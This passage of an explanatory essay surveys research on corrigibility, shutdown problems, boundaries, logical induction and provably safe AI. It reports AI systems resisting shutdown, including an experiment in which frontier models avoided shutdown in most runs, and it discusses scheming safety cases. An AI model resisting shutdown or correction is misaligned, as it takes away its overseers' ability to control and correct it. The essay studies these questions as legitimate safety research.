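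A different approach makes the agent unsure what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, the agent tries to serve a person whose preferences it does not fully know, so it treats her wish to switch it off as evidence that it is making a mistake. But this requires the agent to be trying to serve her already, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, and nobody knows how to ensure that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also cites work by Garber and colleagues in which even an agent that shares the person's goals may resist shutdown if it has private information.

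Later theorems show why simple repairs fail. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

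The theorem allows for an agent with no preference either way, and Thornley's own proposal uses this. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, the agent has incomplete preferences and is neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time. This neutrality differs from exact indifference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a pound to the salary, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference after the pound is added. Similarly, the extra 0.1 from dismantling the button need not sway an agent that has no preference between being shut down and carrying on.

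In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi proves a broader impossibility result. If an agent maximises a single reward added up over time, no choice of that reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of problems where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. In these problems, tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward available without tampering. Nayebi's alternative gives the agent several objectives in strict order, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are equal. *The Oversight Game* describes this as provably corrigible without any uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports a method of altering any goal so that it meets four of the criteria, with an extension for the criterion about new agents.

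In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still called designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction an unsolved problem. This is compatible with the positive results, because they mostly change the kind of agent one tries to build. The theorems also assume an agent that already has the stated preferences, and developers do not know how to train a neural network to have exactly those preferences. Thorstad adds that the proposed solutions greatly reduce performance.

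Researchers don't agree on which requirements to include. Thorstad drops the one against causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. He also limits the problem to specified circumstances, because resisting shutdown might sometimes be desirable.

The same vagueness affects experiments. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to comply, these rates fell to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. But when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the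 resistance disappeared. Without an agreed definition of resistance, it is hard to say how much of the original result was disobedience and how much was confusion about the instructions.

### Boundaries

Harm and corrigibility both depend on what particular people want. In a series of posts in 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, proposed starting from boundaries, which are more physical. Cells have membranes, families have fences and countries have borders, and much of what people mean by leaving others alone is respecting such boundaries. If researchers could define a boundary mathematically, a specification might require an AI system not to break through anyone's, without listing everything people value.

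Critch divides the world into an agent's interior V, the part A through which it acts, the part P through which the world acts on it, and the environment E. For a person, A might include the hands and P the eyes and ears. A good boundary lets information in only through P and out only through A. With a prime for the next moment in time, he measures the leaks as

inward leak = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

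outward leak = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

I is conditional mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, given the variables after the bar. If the inward leak is zero, knowing the environment does not help predict the agent's next state once the agent's present state, including its senses, is known. The boundary is perfect if both leaks are zero, though real boundaries only come close.

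Bits do not measure damage, which is a problem if this is used as a specification. Suppose a household's official entrances are its door, letterbox and phone line. The family can hear through the wall whether the neighbour's television is on, which is equally likely either way each minute. That leaks one bit per minute. A fault also gives the neighbour's equipment a 1% chance each minute of overwriting the on/off setting of a medical pump in the house, with either setting equally likely. That leaks only about 0.005 bits per minute. A cap of 0.01 bits per minute would therefore forbid the television and permit the fault.

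The formulas also have no term for consent. A surgeon with a patient's permission and an attacker without it may make physically similar cuts. Another difficulty is that the boundaries can depend on the choice of variables, so two engineers who model the same household differently could find different ones. Critch built on Markov blankets, a statistical notion of a set of variables that screens off one part of a model from the rest. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticise researchers for treating these features of a model as if they were physical edges in the world.

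Dalrymple took up the idea in the plan he developed before Safeguarded AI. He conjectured that a fairly short list of conditions that people could read and check would be enough to rule out catastrophe, even if it left out most of what people care about. He compared this to protecting someone's hearing by limiting the volume, which requires no theory of music. Critch's boundaries looked like a good source of such conditions, but nobody appears to have published a general specification based on boundaries that a gatekeeper could check.

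The idea has worked better where engineers draw the boundaries themselves. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a related property for computer systems called non-interference, which means that nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. A computer system has explicit users, inputs and outputs, so there is much less argument about where the boundary lies.

### Logical induction

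Agent foundations has also produced work that its own researchers regard as a success. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Critch and Soares, published *Logical Induction* in 2016. They wanted to know how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

Standard probability theory has no good account of uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and so gives every provable statement probability 1. But someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π might sensibly give a 10% probability to its being 7, even though the definition of π determines the digit.

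Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. A separate process slowly lists proved statements. The traders are reasonably fast (polynomial-time) programs that buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

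Suppose that in a long series of distant digits, a tenth are 7, with no pattern that a fast program could find, but the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 20 cents. A trader that sold one share in each statement would receive 20 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average. With careful budgeting, it could profit forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, even though nobody told the reasoner anything about digits.

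The paper proves that a program can meet this criterion. Each day, the program works out how a weighted combination of traders would respond to every possible set of prices, then finds prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Many other properties follow from the criterion alone. The probabilities settle over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probability promptly, even when the proofs take far longer to find. It also learns to place some trust in its own future beliefs, which matters for theories of agents that reason about themselves.

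So far, the market idea has been used mainly by other theorists. Kosoy adapted it in 2017 to forecasting with models that describe only part of the world. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer built on the idea in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* to study how agents with limited computing power should choose actions. The program in the original paper is much too slow to run on anything interesting, and it guarantees results only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is.

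In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, the post's author lists logical induction among the reasonably good concepts we already have for thinking about self-improving agents. The author adds that agents built from such theory tend to be impractical compared with ordinary machine learning and also become opaque as they run. For safety, understanding one specific agent may matter more than understanding agency in general.

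### When is a notion clear enough?

The general agreement among researchers that Dovetail hopes for is weak evidence by itself that a definition is right, because the field is small and its members read the same things. Researchers can also agree too early. One commenter on *We are confused about agency* compares the present with biology after Linnaeus, who classified living things in the eighteenth century. A biologist then might have felt that the confusion was over, unable to imagine what evolution and genetics would later explain. The post's author thinks our theories of agency are further along than that, but neither can prove their view in advance.

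A definition passes a more demanding test if it gives the right answer in new cases without adjustment. The definitions of harm do only moderately well. Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues can tailor their results by choosing which causal paths to count. Richens and colleagues complain that the default utility is sometimes hard to choose without working backwards from the desired verdict. Both complaints seem fair. A specification can acceptably include an input that people must choose if they can choose it before they know which action it will permit.

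Another good sign is when people who start from different places arrive at the same notion. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave very different definitions of what a procedure can compute, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Work on defining harm has taken a small step in this direction. Richens and colleagues show that in simple cases Beckers and colleagues' strictest definition matches their own, if one takes the worst case over all default actions and ignores outcomes above the default utility. Logical induction has a different strength, in that much follows from its single criterion and others have built on it. The work on boundaries has little of either strength.

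A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In practice, a concept in a safety case is clear enough if an outsider can apply it and get the same answer as the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is not capable enough at scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, to cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal definition of severe harm and no classification of harms by type or likelihood. They would have expected something like the patient outcomes in a medical safety case or the injury scales that car makers use. Elsewhere, DeepMind gives examples at either extreme and leaves the exact threshold to society. Leaving that decision to society is defensible, but a verifier has no threshold to check until somebody sets one.

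## Why might clarification have to come first?

The two engineers who disagreed about rerouting power could reduce their dispute to one number, because they at least agreed on what a blackout was. Some researchers expect very capable AI to raise disputes in which people lack even that much common ground. Their main argument is short:

1. A proof shows that a system meets its specification, and nothing beyond that.
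2. The specifications that matter for very capable AI use notions that nobody can yet define mathematically, such as harm, help and control.
3. So no proof will show that a very capable AI system is safe until somebody defines those notions.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI of human-level generality, and they expect it to become feasible soon. But they want to prove that systems satisfy "human-specified requirements", so people still have to write the requirements, and the disagreement is about whether they can do so.

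Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an invitation to co-write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks world models and safety specifications are very hard to write because safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around the machine. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), he suggested trying to write both for a biology lab, in a way that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for research on spreading genes through wild populations. He still supports research on guarantees as one part of a varied portfolio.

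A commenter on a different post with the same title, *Provably Safe AI*, illustrates the problem with a simple-sounding requirement, that an AI system should refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. To verify this, we would have to state it in terms of the system's inputs and outputs. The commenter says we have no clue how to define "virus" in those terms without getting all kinds of corner cases wrong, even less clue about "terrorist", and less again about "help". The commenter also thinks the gap between today's specifications and this one is far greater than the gap between this one and the most complex safety properties people usually discuss. If so, choosing a modest-sounding goal for a general-purpose assistant saves very little work.

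### Three kinds of specification

The strength of the argument depends on whether and how safety can be specified. Safety may be formally specifiable, meaning that people can define a safe AI system and turn the definition into something a computer can check. It may be only informally specifiable, meaning that people can define it in mathematics or philosophy but never produce a computational version. Or it may be non-specifiable, meaning that nobody will ever write down a definition.

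Richens and colleagues' definition of harm shows what the informal case could look like. The formula is exact, but applying it to everything an AI system might do would require a causal model of the whole world, which nobody has. Mathematicians can still prove theorems about an agent that uses the formula. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose stated aim is provably beneficial AI, largely has this kind of proof in mind. Such proofs can guide designers, but they don't provide a check that a gatekeeper could run.

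Formal verification therefore applies only if safety is formally specifiable, and few people seem to expect that it is, at least for safety in general. This is a difficulty for guaranteed-safe AI and also for the argument that clarification should come first. If safety is non-specifiable, years of work on definitions will not produce one. If it is only informally specifiable, clarification may succeed and still not produce anything a verifier can use. The argument for clarifying first therefore also depends on the premise that the missing definitions exist and that people can find them in a form precise enough to check. The partial success with harm is weak evidence for this.

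The usual reply is to specify something narrower. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have proposed DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer could specify this with a list of forbidden sequences, without defining "terrorist" or "help", but a new pathogen would not be on the list.

Similar gaps appear even with mechanical locks. One project Goldhaber and Omohundro propose is a provably unpickable lock. A commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that the most important infrastructure should be proven secure against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Such a proof wouldn't require a list of possible picking tools. He would also separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that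 checks it, so that the part an attacker can reach reveals nothing about the correct key.

This is a good answer for locks, because whether a lock has opened is a physical fact that everybody agrees on. It does not work for "help" or "harm", because considering a wider class of attackers does not settle what counts as an attack. The specification argument seems right about requirements that refer to people's intentions, beliefs or interests, but it is much weaker for requirements about voltages, DNA sequences or access to a machine.

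### What cryptography suggests

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a widely used cryptography library, made the case for pessimism to Omohundro in the same August 2024 discussion. Goldhaber and Omohundro had written that AI could help produce provably effective rules for money, voting and contracts. Dai asked whether anyone could formalise such things given how little philosophers understand about human values and agency. In an example of his own, he builds an impregnable fortress around himself, and an AI system then talks him into giving up his goals with an extremely convincing but wrong argument. It is unclear whether he has kept his property rights, and he doesn't see how to define a person as "secure" without referring to the person's goals.

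Dai also warned that in his own field, cryptography, security proofs often turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition of security. This still happens after decades of practice. He expects proofs of AI safety to be harder and more prone to error, and he doesn't expect anyone to have decades to improve them.

Omohundro's answer separated the near term from the long term. He argued that AI systems will soon attack voting, banking and communication, and that only automated defences will be fast enough to respond. These defences need rules, and attackers will exploit the rules unless somebody proves them robust against defined classes of attack. None of this requires a settled philosophy of human values. He agreed that important philosophical questions remain for later, but thought people shouldn't try to solve them all now. As a start, he suggested formalising existing mechanisms, such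 as prediction markets and quadratic voting, where each extra vote on the same issue costs more than the last.

Dai replied that this was feasible but much less ambitious. A proof that software implements a voting rule correctly does not stop anybody from designing a bioweapon with AI, or from persuading Dai with a bad argument, so he did not see how the programme could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said that only the initial stage was unambitious, since nobody can rely on an automated contract unless the hardware beneath it is unbreakable. He would welcome a pause, but expected it to be short and wanted people to use it to build these foundations. Dai then asked whether any expert in formal methods thought these classes of attack could feasibly be defined in the near future, given that in cryptography "it took decades" to refine concepts that seem much simpler. Omohundro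 did not reply to that question in the thread.

The historical record mostly supports Dai. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The RSA scheme followed a year later. "Secure" then meant roughly that nobody could recover the message, which is too weak a requirement. If the message is either "yes" or "no" and the scheme always encrypts a given message in the same way, as RSA originally did, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the message she intercepted.

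Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali ruled this out in 1982 with a definition called semantic security. It requires that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form that she could not have worked out without it. Cryptographers usually use an equivalent test, a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, somebody picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which one it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly with probability noticeably above one half.

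This definition was also too weak for some purposes, because it covers only attackers who eavesdrop. Some semantically secure schemes let a rival in an auction turn an encrypted bid of 100 into an encrypted bid of 200 without learning either number. Attackers may also be able to send encrypted messages and see how the recipient reacts. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung studied a version of the game in which the attacker can have messages decrypted before the challenge arrives. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker continue afterwards, with any message except the challenge. Schemes that allow bids to be altered in this way fail the stronger definition, because the attacker could have the altered bid decrypted and work out the original.

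So it took about fifteen years to get from the invention of public-key cryptography to the definition that cryptographers now usually want. Seven years later, in 1998, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published the first practical scheme with a proof that it met this definition under standard assumptions. "Decades" is a slight exaggeration for the definition alone, but about right for the definition and scheme together. Keeping a message secret is also a far narrower notion than safety.

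Both kinds of mistake that Dai fears have happened. In 2001 Shoup reported a gap in the accepted, seven-year-old security proof of a popular way of preparing messages for RSA, though other researchers soon found a valid proof for the case people used. In 2002 Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved the security of several repaired versions of SSH, the standard method for logging in to a remote computer. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered fragments of text from SSH connections with an attack that the existing proofs did not cover. The proofs treated decryption as a single step. Real software first decrypted a message's length and then waited for that many bytes, so an attacker could send bytes one at a time and infer the decrypted length from when the software closed the connection.

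However, definitions didn't always come first in cryptography. RSA came five years before semantic security, and Goldwasser and Micali had a real scheme to criticize. Cryptographers built systems, broke them, and learned from the breaks what their definitions had missed.

One episode in cryptography supports putting definitions first. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a recorded web session by sending the server about a million altered messages and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted. Rackoff and Simon's definition of security had covered attacks of this kind for seven years, but the designers of web encryption had not used a scheme that met it. If they had, they would have prevented the damage.

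It is also debatable how far the example of cryptography extends. In a discussion of *A brief case for theorems*, one participant listed fields such as vehicle crash testing, home security, computer security and the protection of nuclear launch codes, and could not think of any in which theorem-proving is very helpful. Another replied that high-security computer systems and the consensus mechanisms behind cryptocurrencies do rely on proofs. Proofs have helped more with securing messages than with securing homes, because a protocol limits what an attacker can send, while nothing comparable limits how a burglar can break in.

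For AI safety, the precedent supports Dai's estimate of how slow and error-prone the work will be, but it supports alternating between conceptual clarification and formal projects more than finishing one before starting the other. Alternating depends on surviving the failures. When somebody broke an encryption scheme, people lost secrets and then replaced the scheme, but Dai is concerned about AI systems that people may be unable to replace after a failure.

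### Rockets, boilers and aeroplanes

The best-known analogy for the clarify-first position comes from *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is set in a world where people build aircraft and increasingly powerful rockets but have neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Beth works at a mathematical institute that studies how to reach the Moon. Alfonso assumes that rocket builders will work out the steering as they go, and asks about practical matters such as wind and fuel. Beth answers that nobody yet knows which way to point a rocket, even in a world without wind. Her colleagues are studying how fast a cannonball would have to be fired to circle the Earth for ever. They study this, though nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, because they can't solve even this idealised problem and so must be missing something basic.

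The argument's first premise is that people can't aim at a distant target without concepts that describe how things travel towards it. Its second is that AI researchers lack the corresponding concepts for aiming an advanced mind at a goal. The conclusion is that they should find those concepts before they build. The first premise is the weak point, because many technologies worked long before anyone understood them.

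Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824 and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl published the first practical theory of how a whole wing produces lift. Chinese armies were firing rockets by the thirteenth century, some 400 years before Newton. Engineers have likewise trained very capable language models without a good theory of why the training works.

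But Beth could accept all of these cases, because the early engines and aeroplanes worked but were not safe. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but reaching that rate took decades. Engineers did it partly by investigating crashes. Medieval rockets were useful without any theory because a gunner could see where one landed and adjust the next. A flight to the Moon allows much less correction, and its planners could calculate with Newton's laws.

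The history suggests a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's: engineers can start without the basic concepts if failures are visible, survivable and frequent enough to learn from, but they need to understand more in advance if a failure might be final. People who expect the first serious failure of a very capable AI system to be irreversible will find the rocket analogy apt, while those who expect many smaller failures first will find boilers a better comparison. The rocket analogy can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that AI is like a Moon flight.

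### The dispute over "We are confused about agency"

Yudkowsky's claim that the basic concepts are missing has critics within agent foundations. Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* questions the slogan in its title, though he is only 65% confident that "confused" misdescribes the state of knowledge. Much of the argument is in the comments, between Wyeth and people who know the field well.

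Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, objected that Wyeth had misunderstood the slogan. Ngo said it means that the current paradigm, expected utility maximisation, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one can be found, not that the field has no paradigm. (An agent that maximises expected utility weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total.) The field has no common view on this, since Dovetail calls agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic".

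*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes one limitation of the current paradigm. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The agent then maximises expected utility. Even a rock does so, under a utility function that rewards lying still. We therefore can't predict anything about an AI system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know which utility functions are plausible, and the theory doesn't specify those.

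Ngo compared the situation with physics before Einstein. A physicist then could have argued that, because many successful equations used space and time, people should concentrate on whichever confusions affected their specific problems. Ngo thought this would have been a mistake. Wyeth replied that Einstein did work on a specific problem, the fact that light has the same measured speed for observers moving at different speeds, and that most scientific progress outside physics does not replace one elegant theory with another. He thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents, but he expects no equally clean theory for bounded agents, those with limited computing power. Different theories may describe different aspects of them.

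Another commenter argued that a theory of bounded agents ought to turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits on computation disappear, much as relativity turns into Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth pointed out that a theory of bounded agents would have to meet this condition, but that this doesn't show such a theory exists. In philosophical terms, the underlying question is whether agency is a natural kind, a category like gold that exists independently of how people classify things. In the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, a commenter replies that if a natural kind is just a concept that is useful in science, agency qualifies as much as many concepts in biology do. That is a fair point, but a concept can be useful in science without having a single elegant theory.

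Wyeth then made his strongest claim, that AI safety is "fundamentally an engineering problem, not a scientific problem", because it aims for a particular effect, like landing someone on the Moon, and people usually achieve such effects by removing one obstacle after another. The commenter who had raised the theory of bounded agents replied that in an engineering problem the relevant principles are already known and the remaining question is how much safety to pay for. By that standard, AI safety is about where rocketry was in 1903, when Tsiolkovsky published his equation relating a rocket's change of speed to the fuel it burns, 66 years before anyone stood on the Moon. Wyeth said that an engineering problem can contain scientific problems. The commenter accepted the facts but thought the scientific part was so much larger that calling it a subproblem was misleading.

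By this point, the two disagreed mainly about a label. Wyeth's label still affects priorities, because an engineer looks only for the theory that the design requires. He also argued that designing something predictable is often easier than checking an arbitrary design by someone else. For example, programmers can write programs that a computer can verify, although no general method can verify every program.

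Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, gave the most direct case for general theory. He had looked for the missing ideas in several fields and found few of them. He was pessimistic mainly because an advanced AI system may rewrite itself. A researcher might find the part of the system that makes it defer to people, but without a general theory of minds could not tell whether that part would survive the rewriting. Wyeth thought it a strategic mistake to focus on the core of what a mind is when the goal is to understand something more specific, such as what trust is. Another commenter wanted even more understanding than Benson-Tilsen did, comparable to being able to build a working mitochondrion from scratch.

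Benson-Tilsen's argument is a good one for systems that redesign themselves, but it has much less force for a fixed controller behind a gatekeeper. Wyeth agreed with his critics on the point that matters most for the order of work. If the claim is that we lack the concepts needed to align AI, he wrote, "then I agree". His scepticism about the slogan therefore supports spending the effort on narrower notions such as corrigibility and communication, but not building first and defining later, at least for very capable systems.

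### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI did more than any other organisation to promote clarification, so its turn to other work looks like evidence against clarification. But MIRI gave up two research programmes at different times, which matters for interpreting that evidence.

In 2018 MIRI announced that it was putting much of its effort into new research directions, most of which it kept confidential. This research combined theory with a lot of programming and included a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than neural networks. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported that the work had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. The agent foundations work was separate and continued. The failure is therefore poor evidence about pure clarification, and if anything it counts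 against trying to move quickly from half-formed concepts to software.

Yudkowsky was already gloomy about the whole field in 2021. When an anonymous participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* asked whether his outlook was due mainly to technical or social difficulties, he said technical, and that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better.

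MIRI announced a new strategy in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. He also wrote that the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would therefore prioritise policy and communication, aiming for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. It kept research as a lower priority at first, but ended its agent foundations programme later that year.

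These reasons concern the time available. Bourgon did not write that the definitions had proved unnecessary, or that MIRI now preferred demonstrations. MIRI's new strategy fits the clarify-first argument quite well, because if the definitions have to come first and won't be ready in time, the remaining option is to delay whatever depends on them.

Still, slow progress suggests that the work is hard, as well as that it may take too long. MIRI worked on its agent foundations agenda for ten years and produced logical induction and a clear statement of the corrigibility problem, but no definition that a developer could use to make a powerful system safe. That record should lower anyone's estimate of how much the next researcher would achieve, but not to zero, since the team was small and cryptography needed fifteen years and a much larger community to define secrecy properly. How much the record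 matters for funding depends on how many years remain and whether AI systems can speed up the work on definitions. If governments agreed to halt AI development, the same researchers would have more time, so a funder convinced that clarification must come first could reasonably spend the next pound on policy.

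## Why might demonstration projects come first, and can they deliver guarantees?

A halt to AI development would give researchers time to work on definitions, but Goldhaber and Omohundro don't expect one to hold. In *Provably Safe AI* they argue that if the United States paused, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up, and that any group can already release a powerful model on a file-sharing network. (A commenter replied that even a partial pause helps, because fewer people would be working on AI that might kill everyone.) They therefore look for work that would help even if AI development continues at full speed, and most of their proposals would protect things an AI system could attack.

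### Protecting the targets first

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an AI system's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Many such actions need equipment. They discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. In their proposal, the AI chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each contain hardware that blocks any action until it has checked a proof that the action meets a specification. The attackers need all three of the design, the DNA and the drones, so one working check would stop them. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

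Demonstration projects can begin before anyone has defined harm. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. Choosing a better code doesn't require a theory of agency, though it doesn't require a formal proof either.

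A second argument for building early is that regulators can hardly demand a kind of evidence that nobody has ever produced, so a working example would expand what they can require. In the United States, companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug meets certain standards before they can sell it, and this requirement has led them to invest heavily in clinical trials. Tegmark and Omohundro want a similar rule for AI, with hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof of compliance.

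Goldhaber and Omohundro think the opportunity to introduce such rules may come suddenly, because societies tend to act on a threat only after it has caused harm. When they wrote in 2024, a prediction market gave a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. If an AI-powered attack brought down a power grid, politicians would quickly look for something to require or buy, and a small network already verified from hardware to software would be ready to copy. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds that proofs could help rivals cooperate. For example, two countries could agree to limit the computation they use to train AI, and each could check the other's compliance without having to trust it or learn its secrets.

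Building systems also exposes which concepts are missing. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, a flaw in computer memory. In the digital model that chip designers use, reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged. But in most real memory chips, certain patterns of access flip bits in neighbouring rows, and attackers can use this to discover cryptographic keys. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably require a formal model that includes the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. People learned that the digital model was inadequate because the chips existed and somebody attacked them, and it is hard to see how they would have learned it from a better definition of memory.

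A participant in a related discussion thought demonstrations and tutorials would be more useful than principles, because the people who build and maintain systems mostly don't know how to use proofs in practice. Resolving their philosophical confusions would not help them much. This seems right for power grids and voting machines, where Goldhaber and Omohundro want to start.

The plan is very large, however. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* guessed that even with powerful AI assistance, it would take five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Omohundro replied that if AI progresses as fast as some people predict, AI systems will do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but doubted that people would change their habits and replace physical infrastructure in time. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the main uncertainty, and suspected that the big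 changes would come only after AI had caused disasters. If he is right, there is little hope of protecting most infrastructure before the attacks start, but there is still a good case for having tested designs ready.

### What the projects would build

*Provably Safe AI* lists fourteen projects, some of which would produce tools and others devices. (Its authors would mostly prepare for better AI tools instead of building large systems with today's, which bears on timing.)

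One project would translate between formal languages. By 2023 mathematicians had proved more than 100,000 theorems in Lean, where a computer checks every step. A programmer working in Dafny, which checks code against its specification, can't use those theorems. Someone verifying a tank controller in Dafny might have to prove the inequality behind its certificate again, even if a Lean user had already proved it.

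Another project would build small networks verified from end to end, such as a provably secure camera system. The camera might sign every picture with a secret key and erase the key if it sensed tampering. Anyone could then confirm that a picture came from that camera unaltered. This would be useful evidence when generated images are common, although the proof would not stop somebody from photographing a generated image on a screen.

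The project that drew the most technical criticism is a library of standard statistical and machine-learning methods, each with proven bounds on how it can behave. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce one with useful bounds. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and the chips that run AI models don't always add in the same order. Omohundro replied that a proof can show safety without predicting the exact result, by calculating an interval that must contain the result and showing that the interval lies outside the unsafe region.

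Another commenter objected that for a large language model these intervals become too wide to be useful. Omohundro agreed that this can happen and gave as the simplest example the function x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a program that treats the two x's separately has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so its interval runs from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into ten pieces and treating each in turn narrows the interval to −0.1 to 0.1. But with twelve inputs, ten pieces each would give a trillion combinations, and a language model has far more than twelve inputs. Cleverer methods keep track of which quantities depend on each other, though the commenter expected the computation they need to grow out of control as well.

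The commenter also thought that an adversary who controlled the order of addition could push a model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the bound Omohundro wants is false, so no theorem-prover can prove it.

Omohundro's main answer was to leave the large model as it is and have it write a small program for the task, with a proof for a gatekeeper to check. The commenter thought this would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if people applied it to every dangerous use of AI. Hatfield-Dodds agrees in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He is happy to use verified software wherever it outperforms machine learning, but he expects many tasks where it doesn't, and people will need another way to manage the risks of those tasks.

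### Does a world model have to match the AI it checks?

Proving that a neural network's actions are safe, instead of proving that the network itself is safe, makes the guarantee depend more on the world model. When Joar Skalse announced the framework paper online in 2024, a critic argued that a useful world model would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI system it is used to check.

Suppose the AI system writes software, and the gatekeeper has to block code that contains a hidden security flaw. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from safe code, a cautious gatekeeper has to block all code. Making the model more conservative doesn't help, because it still can't tell the two apart. The critic added that predicting only the variables that matter for safety doesn't help much either, since almost anything in the world can influence them. The critic argued by analogy that predicting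 only the lower-case version of scientific papers is as hard as predicting the full papers.

Skalse answered that narrow specifications need only narrow models. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure under certain assumptions without modelling the people who use it. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the Earth's climate. He thought the same might be true of requirements such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer".

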